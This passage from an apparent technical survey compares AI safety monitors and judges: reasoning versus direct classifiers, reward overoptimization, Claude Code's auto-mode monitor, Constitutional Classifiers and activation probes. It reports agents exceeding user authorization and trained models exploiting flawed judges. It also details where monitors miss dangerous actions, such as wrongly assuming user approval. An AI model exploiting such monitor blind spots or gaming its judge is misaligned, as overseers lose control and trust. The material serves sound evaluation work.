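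*FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model trained to give a risk score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. An operator can also choose the threshold using a small set of labeled cases. This procedure maximizes F1 by default, so an operator with a false-alarm limit would need to choose the threshold by that limit instead.

### Model size at a 1% false-alarm rate

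The Lynx results allow a direct comparison between a small monitor that reasons and a larger one that doesn't. They come from hallucination detection.

| Detector | Accuracy | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | Catch rate at 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, direct | 71.9% | 46.5% | 71.6% |
| 8B, reasoning | 83.0% | 35.4% | 77.9% |
| 70B, direct | 76.4% | 56.0% | 81.9% |
| 70B, reasoning | 86.5% | 52.7% | 81.1% |

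The small reasoning detector is 6.6 points more accurate than the large direct one, but at a 1% false-alarm rate its catch rate is 20.6 points lower. The large direct detector also catches more at 15%, which suggests that its low accuracy comes mainly from a badly placed default threshold. About half the cases in most of these test sets are hallucinations. With that mix, the large detector would be about 83.5% accurate at a 15% false-alarm rate, slightly better than the small reasoning detector at its default threshold. An operator who compared only default accuracy would choose the reasoning detector, even though moving the large detector's threshold would improve accuracy by as much.

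Chegini and colleagues list identical catch rates for the two Lynx sizes on FinanceBench, one of the six test sets. This is probably a copying error. FinanceBench has a small weight in the average, so correcting the error is unlikely to change the ranking.

Turning reasoning off in the 8-billion-parameter Lynx raised its catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points and saved money. Switching from that setup to the 70-billion-parameter model added another 9.5 points but used almost nine times as much computation.

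On safety classification, size added much less. The direct Qwen models caught 33.5% at 7 billion parameters and 36.1% at 32 billion, while the 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning caught only 24.1%. The option that needed the least compute came within 2.6 points of the best. Na's 395-million-parameter encoder also beat a larger reasoning model. At 1% false alarms, it caught 44.8%, while the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Their different designs may explain part of the gap, but GuardReasoner's figure is close to the 13.8% that the Apple team measured for a larger model trained on the same data.

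### Whether the problem appears elsewhere

In a second experiment, Na found that 99.8% of the scores from the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner for text and images were at zero or one. When limited to 1% false alarms, GuardReasoner kept only about a tenth of its recall. The direct classifier, ResponseGuard, produced scores that an operator could use to refer doubtful cases elsewhere. Referring the half of cases with the least certain scores reduced its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

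Judges that score answers show a similar effect. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked models to rate answers from 1 to 9 and looked at the probability of each rating. They measured how spread out the probabilities were for two models, and reasoning concentrated the probability on fewer ratings in every setting for both. When they used the probability-weighted average as the score, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge that rated one answer at a time was 79.3% accurate on RewardBench without reasoning and 72.7% accurate with it.

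The size of the effect may depend on how a model learned to reason. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on scientific questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reduced the crowding of scores at the extremes, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. However, the Apple team found that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 caught only 22.3% of unsafe text with reasoning, compared with 39.9% without. A model whose scores are less crowded on scientific questions may therefore still catch less unsafe text when it reasons.

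### Voting and calibration training

An operator could also sample several chains of reasoning and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. This avoids using the inflated word probabilities, and it worked well in some of Welch and colleagues' tests. On mathematical questions about images, agreement among ten reasoned answers scored 0.684 on their ranking measure, compared with 0.219 for the answer's probability after reasoning and 0.432 for its probability without reasoning.

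But when the model only had to identify a pet's breed, agreement after reasoning scored 0.264 and the direct answer's probability scored 0.710. Reasoning adds little accuracy to either identifying breeds or labeling chat messages, so labeling may be more like identifying breeds than solving mathematical problems. If so, an operator would pay for ten chains of reasoning and get a worse score than from one direct verdict.

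On chat messages, the votes would also be nearly unanimous, leaving the operator hardly any intermediate scores to choose a threshold from. When Na sampled the image-capable GuardReasoner's reasoning five times for each text, two samples disagreed only 2.5% of the time.

Giving more weight to confident votes is unlikely to help. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote. In one 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely to be correct when it was on.

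Training can make a model's confidence more accurate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Yaldiz and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts left their models overconfident. They added a training signal that pushed the verdict word's probability toward 100% when the verdict was right and toward 50% when it was wrong.

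On OpenAI's moderation test set, this reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 10.7 to 7.1 percentage points. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 88.5% compared with 88.8%. But when the same model was trained on labels to answer directly, without any reasoning tokens, its calibration error was only 3.9 points and its accuracy was 88.1%.

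Better calibration also doesn't guarantee more catches at a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor that gave every flag a confidence of 85% and was right 85% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its false alarms from its catches. Yaldiz and colleagues report accuracy and calibration error but not the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, which improved calibration on mathematics and question answering. Confidence stated before reasoning might avoid the inflation, but an operator would have to test whether it ranks harmful cases above harmless ones.

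## Judges used to train other models

A benchmark gives every judge the same answers, but in training the judge's verdicts change the answers it sees later. Suppose a judge always picks the better of two stories, except that it prefers any story with a surprise ending. If such endings mislead it on only 5% of pairs at first, it looks excellent. But those wrong verdicts teach the model being trained to write more surprise endings, so the judge errs more often. If the same number of errors were random, they would largely cancel out, and the model would learn a little more slowly.

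*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead because, during training, the reward model scores only the current outputs of the model being trained. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training. It found that accuracy is a better guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished answers.

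### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization occurs when a model's score from its reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller scalar reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then trained a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored the results.

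The large reward model's score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

R = d × (α − β log d)

where R is the improvement in that score and d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The α term represents the initial gain, and β represents how quickly the small reward model's errors eat into it. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

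Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5. A larger reward model therefore allows a higher peak and more training before quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

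Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust when used to train another model, regardless of their size. If that were also true of generative reward models, an operator could use a benchmark alone to choose between more reasoning and a larger model.

### Seven of eight settings favored direct judges

Raychev and colleagues used a similar design. Their reference judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story got more votes. It predicted correctly for 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 21,800 other pairs, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce those labels.

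Each judge then trained a model to write stories. The judge compared every new pair of stories in both orders, and the training step dropped pairs with conflicting verdicts. The reference judge compared stories saved every 10 steps to produce Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

Reasoning judges agreed with the reference on fixed pairs more often than direct judges did at all five sizes. But training with the direct judge produced the higher-rated story model in seven of eight matched settings.

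| Story model | Judge | Direct judge's lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which means the reference judge would prefer the direct judge's story model about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals account only for chance in the comparisons between stories. Each result comes from a single training run, so repeating the training could change some gaps by more than the intervals indicate.

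Story models trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's rating of the story model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501.

Training the judge for longer could also make it less useful for training other models. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training. The version that was 79.2% accurate on fixed pairs trained a better story model than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. This result, from one smaller experiment, contradicts the idea that judges with equal error on fixed data are equally useful for training.

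### What a larger judge added

Larger judges trained better story models, even when the judge was already larger than the model it was training. In a fit to all 16 runs, doubling a direct judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, and doubling a reasoning judge's size with a gain of 116. The fit estimates six coefficients from only 16 runs, so it summarizes them well but is a weak basis for predicting others. The gains from larger reasoning judges were uneven. A 4-billion-parameter story model reached a peak rating of 1,507 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but 1,451 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

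A direct judge costs less to run than a reasoning judge of the same size, so in seven of the eight settings an operator who chose the reasoning judge would have paid more for a worse result. The 4-billion-parameter direct judge, with a peak of 1,488, did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token and writes far more tokens.

An operator could also spend the savings on a larger story model. With direct judges, an 8-billion-parameter story model and a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,645 over the run's five best snapshots, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the larger story model did worse, averaging 1,402 against 1,488 for the smaller one, perhaps because larger story models exploit a flawed judge sooner. Under a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter story model peaked at around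 step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320.

### Doubts about the reversal

Direct judges learned by imitating the correct verdict, whereas reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts regardless of how the judge reached them. Raychev and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 83.2% accuracy with it, but only 64.7% when trained to imitate written reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training method.

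The reference judge also gives direct verdicts, so it may favor judges that do the same. It learned from stories written by people but then had to rate stories written by models. The researchers suggest that on unfamiliar text, a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the preferences of the model it started from. A direct judge and the reference judge could then share preferences that have little to do with good writing. Nobody has tested this explanation.

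A small check with a second judge strengthens this doubt. The researchers took the best story models from two settings and had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of their stories. It preferred the direct judge's story model in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The Elo gaps in those settings imply about 60 wins. Some disagreement is natural because the second judge used different criteria, but its results support at most a much smaller advantage. The second judge also belongs to the same model family and gives direct verdicts, so the check is not fully independent.

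High ratings did not guarantee varied writing either. In one setting, the best story model trained with the direct judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. Creative writing has no answer key, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with trained judges on mathematics, code or safety.

### A study that favored reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. Yixin Liu's team at Meta and Yale is separate from the DeepSeek-GRM and GuardReasoner teams. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. The team trained the reasoning judges first to imitate its written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning. They used the judges to train general chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

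The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference on fixed data (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and how the reference scored the chat models during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with scoring guides | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |
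| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

Scores on fixed data were misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet chat models trained with it ended up with much lower scores. Larger direct judges raised the peak score and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it. A scoring guide for each prompt, written by the reference judge, raised agreement further but didn't prevent the decline either.

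Few other experiments come as close to testing a small reasoning judge against a larger direct one. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote 982 reasoning tokens on average. If the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote as many for a 1,000-token input, it would do about 57% as much arithmetic as the 14-billion-parameter direct judge. It would cost about 1.7 times as much if output tokens were priced at five times the rate of input tokens.

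Judges that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens led to severe overoptimization, and those that wrote 200 did better but did not match the ones that wrote 982. Reasoning at that length took a lot of compute during training, and the researchers ran the judges on as many chips as they used to train the chat models.

However, the chat models earned their highest scores largely by misleading the reference judge rather than giving better answers. The result therefore shows that small reasoning judges can closely reproduce the reference judge's preferences and weaknesses, but not that they train more useful models.

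The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, reasoning judges that learned only from rewards for correct verdicts did poorly. The successful reasoning judges had copied the reference's reasoning, which was impossible in the story experiment because that reference wrote none. In each study, the more successful judges also matched the reference in whether they reasoned before giving a verdict. A fairer test would use both a direct and a reasoning reference and ask people to rate the results.

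### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can easily pick the better one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models comparing two answers often chose the better one but gave a flawed critique. It found that models rarely reached the right answer to mathematics problems through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

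In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for short advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred the response that named the app and stayed under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini and the larger o3 both picked that response, but o3-mini's reasoning cited its emoji and layout, while o3's cited the length and the other response's failure to name the app. A benchmark that scores only the choice gives both models full marks, but a judge that reasons like o3-mini would teach a model it was used to train to add emoji.

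*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning judges whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. One was the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, whose developers had rewarded it only for correct choices. The other was an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, that model's performance kept improving with the smaller judge and collapsed with the larger one.

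The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of the larger judge's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the smaller judge. They then trained some Qwen3 judges with a reward for every correct verdict, and others with a reward only when the verdict was correct and the reasons were sound. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter judge. The last column gives the average benchmark score of the model trained using that judge, which was 53.9 before training.

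| Training of the 14B judge | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarding verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Rewarding verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

A model trained using an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned from verdicts and reasons scored 59.7, slightly better than one trained using a 14-billion-parameter judge that had learned from verdicts alone. Better training therefore made up for the smaller judge's 6 billion fewer parameters, and it added no compute per verdict beyond any change in the length of the judge's reasoning.

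Across the judges tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's score, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Only a handful of judges were tested, and the one collapse may account for much of the pattern. In one case that doesn't fit, rewarding verdicts alone made the reasons worse but barely changed the trained model's score.

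Wang, Liu and colleagues report similar results with a sparse 30-billion-parameter judge. On a creative writing benchmark, the model in training scored 41.1% before training with a judge, 62.0% after training with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts, and 69.1% with a judge also rewarded for its reasons. The share of the judge's listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training. When the judge was also rewarded for matching the reasons of human experts, almost none of its reasons lacked a comparison.

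These findings may explain why reasoning judges performed poorly in the story experiment, which also rewarded only verdicts. But neither study trained a direct judge on the same data, so judges with sound reasons might still be no better than direct ones for training other models.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Many reinforcement learning methods need a numerical score for each answer, but a generative reward model may only indicate which of two answers is better. A common solution is to compare each new answer with a standard one and use the probability of the verdict word as the reward. Reasoning pushes that probability toward zero or one, as it did in the Apple tests, so a slightly better answer and a much better one can receive the same reward.

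In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead compared several answers to the same prompt and rewarded each for the number of comparisons it won. They used Llama judges with 3 and 8 billion parameters to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the trained model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 when it reasoned before answering.

| Source of the reward | 3B judge | 8B judge |
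|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Verdict probability without reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Number of wins, with reasoning | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Number of wins, with reasoning and 8 votes | 37.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning made little difference when rewards came from probabilities. Counting wins instead added several points, but the researchers did not try it with direct judges, so the same gain may have been possible without reasoning. The story experiment used verdicts, so the use of probabilities can't explain why its reasoning judges did worse.

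Voting made a small judge roughly as useful as a larger one, but took more computation. With rewards from wins, the 3-billion-parameter judge with eight votes did better than the 8-billion-parameter judge with one vote on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2, or four of five. If each vote's reasoning was equally long, the eight votes took about three times as much computation to generate as the larger judge's single vote.

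Counting wins also requires more judgments. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, while scoring each answer separately takes eight. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons for large groups by comparing each answer only with a small fixed set. At 1,000 reasoning tokens per comparison, all 28 would take 28,000 tokens for a single prompt, whereas a direct judge would write fewer than 100.

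## Monitoring systems in production

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published figures on monitors they built for their own products. Each company uses a cascade, so it runs an expensive check on only a small share of cases.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a monitor approves or blocks actions instead. In the version Anthropic describes, the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

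Claude Code allows many actions without running the monitor. It always allows reading and searching files, which can't change anything. It also allows any action that matches a narrow rule the user has set, and edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those through version control. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

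The monitor first answers with a single token, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "no", the action runs. If it answers "yes", the same model receives the same input again, with the final instruction changed to require careful reasoning, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. In both stages, the monitor has to compare the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorized. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations.

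A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason for the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user.

The reasoning stage's input costs little because the filter has just processed nearly all of it and cached the results. Anthropic does not publish token counts, but suppose the input has 2,000 tokens, 1,900 of them already cached from the previous action, and the monitor writes 500 reasoning tokens. Suppose also that cached text costs 10% of the normal price and output costs five times as much as input. The filter then costs as much per action as about 295 ordinary input tokens, and the reasoning stage costs as much as 2,700 per flagged action. If the filter flags 8.5% of actions, the average cost per action is about 525 tokens. Reasoning about every action would cost 2,790, more than five times as much.

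Caching also makes a larger model less attractive for the second check. A larger model can't use the smaller one's cache, so it would have to process all 2,000 tokens at full price. Its direct verdict would cost more than the smaller model's reasoning if its price per token were more than about 1.35 times the smaller model's. On a 20,000-token input, it would cost over four times as much even if both models had the same price per token.

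### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the filter alone and the full pipeline on three sets of actions. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through.

| Measure | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

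An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterward.

If all 10,000 real actions were harmless, the filter would block 850 of them and the full pipeline only 40. The reasoning stage therefore cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught, and 4% of the synthetic leaks.

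The miss rate on overeager actions is uncertain because the sample is small. Nine misses out of 52 give 17%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The full pipeline caught 83% of overeager actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. In the Apple tests, the fine-tuned safety classifier caught only 40% at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without reasoning. The tasks and models are too different to compare directly, but auto mode shows that a monitor can use reasoning and still catch most dangerous actions with few false alarms.

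Anthropic's result doesn't show that reasoning was the best way to reduce false alarms to 0.4%. The company could also have reached that rate by raising the filter's threshold, so that it blocked only when the probability of "yes" was very high. Anthropic has not published the filter's catch rate at that threshold. If it were also 83%, the reasoning stage would add cost and delay without catching more.

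### Why reasoning released dangerous actions

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated this as permission for the new one.

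The filter makes this mistake less often, probably because it is instructed to block when in doubt. The reasoning stage has to identify the filter's false alarms, and a risky command is often acceptable because the user permitted it. Once the reasoning stage finds something that looks like permission, it may not check whether that permission covers everything the command would do.

Another of Anthropic's tests supports this explanation. When the monitor read only the agent's commands and none of the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. The user's messages help the monitor avoid false alarms, but it can also use them to wrongly excuse dangerous actions.

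Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These errors don't come from missing knowledge about commands or from losing track of a long series of steps. Longer reasoning might make them worse by giving the monitor more chances to find an excuse. A larger model might judge the limits of a request better, but Anthropic has not reported testing either longer reasoning or a larger model.

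### The August 2026 results

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the monitor with the human approval it replaced.

The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester rejected.

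The testers also became less careful over time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's catch rate stayed the same. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many don't read each one closely either.

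Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work could explain part of the gap.

The safety company Apollo Research tested the monitor with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement came mainly from giving the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the project has unsaved work. Some misses could therefore be fixed by adding missing facts to the input, without a larger model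 or longer reasoning.

One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that share if each session had about 26 harmless actions, so the share of sessions with a block can't show whether the monitor is catching anything dangerous.

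Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of attacks that use hidden instructions to turn agents against their users. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded with permission checks and the monitor turned off, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The difference between the two products is therefore mostly due to the agents, not their monitors.

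### Anthropic's first classifiers against misuse

Anthropic uses separate monitors to stop its chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first published version, Constitutional Classifiers, is the pair of direct classifiers described earlier, one for users' messages and one for replies. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the share of real conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

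Sharma and colleagues trained these classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried Sonnet as the monitor, with instructions but no special training, and had one version reason before its verdict. The Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks than any Sonnet version, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less.

A small monitor that answered directly beat a larger one that reasoned. Only the small monitor was trained for the task, so training may explain most of the difference. The result is still useful to an operator who has training data, because a small trained monitor can save money on both model size and reasoning tokens.

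The paper also gives enough detail to separate the cost of a larger model from the cost of reasoning. In 1,000 real conversations, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply was 607. The reasoning monitors wrote about 233 tokens on each input and 250 on each reply. With output tokens priced at five times input tokens, a Sonnet monitor would add about 89% to the chatbot's cost without reasoning and 100% with it. Switching from Sonnet monitors to Haiku classifiers, both without reasoning, reduced the added cost from 89% to 23.7%.

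On inputs this long, reasoning was cheap compared with using a larger model. A Haiku monitor that wrote the same amount of reasoning would have added about 27% to the cost, only 3 percentage points more than one that answered directly. Cost alone is therefore probably not a reason to avoid reasoning here. Speed is a better reason, since the classifier for replies gives a verdict at every token.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data. Larger classifiers caught more at the same false-alarm rate, and generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions at the same catch rate. The Haiku classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions but only 1.5% of an easier set. These results fit the prediction that a larger model helps most when a verdict depends on specialized knowledge.

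### From a cascade to a probe

The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute needed in several steps. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the message and the reply together. This made the system harder to defeat but used 50% more compute.

They then trained a newer version of this classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and put a smaller classifier, about one-third its size and cost, in front of it. The smaller classifier checks all exchanges and escalates about 10% of them to the Haiku classifier, which is the only one that can block anything. The smaller classifier accounts for about 77% of the total cost.

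These numbers are consistent. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the Haiku classifier uses 3. The Haiku classifier runs on 10% of exchanges, so it adds 0.3 units on average. The total is 1.3 units per exchange, and the small classifier's share is 1 / 1.3, or 77%.

Running the Haiku classifier on everything would take 3 units of compute, so the cascade should cut compute by a factor of 2.3. The paper reports a total reduction by a factor of 5.4 relative to the earlier single classifier, but a factor of 3 came from the updated classifier and more efficient software. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, slightly less than the 2.3 estimated from rounded figures.

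The small classifier used most of the remaining compute because it read every exchange. Even if it had escalated nothing, the system would have used 1 unit of compute per exchange. The researchers therefore replaced it with an activation probe that reads the chatbot's internal states at every layer. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

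The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those exchanges gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and the rest to the classifier's. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute is about 0.055 × 3, or 0.165 units. This is about one-eighth of the 1.3 units for the earlier cascade, which matches the reduction the paper reports.

The table compares the four systems. The last column gives the number of serious failures that paid testers found per million attempts.

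| System | Relative compute | Real traffic refused | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then Haiku | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then Haiku | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The version with the probe uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier. In a one-month trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that this version would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0. The 23.7% figure for the first system was measured against a different chatbot, so the 40-fold reduction better indicates how much the monitor's compute fell.

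The same post reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for the comparison in the table, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The cascade without a probe refused even less.

The failure rates are also imprecise, because testers found 13 serious failures in the oldest system but only 2, 5 and 1 in the others. These counts support the claim that the newer systems are harder to defeat than the oldest one, but the newer systems had too few failures to rank them against each other.

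In tests on recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either one alone, and fewer than the small and Haiku classifiers together. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the small classifier's did. Adding a monitor that works differently can therefore help more than adding another language model. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the same test data, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it is.

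Probes have also improved. In earlier work, Anthropic found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. In the newer tests, the probe almost matched the classifier trained from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Google's probe and Gemini cascade

Google built a similar system to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but the results below come from test sets, not live use.

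The cascade has two thresholds. The system passes requests whose probe score is below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one without a second check. It sends only the requests in between to a language model, which receives written instructions and gives a verdict. Anthropic's cascades instead send every suspicious case to the more expensive monitor.

The researchers combined false alarms and misses into one weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The table gives this error along with results on short prompts.

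| Monitor | Weighted error | False alarms on ordinary prompts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| Probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% |

The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model. When the cascade passed about 8% of requests to Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as sending every request to Flash. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

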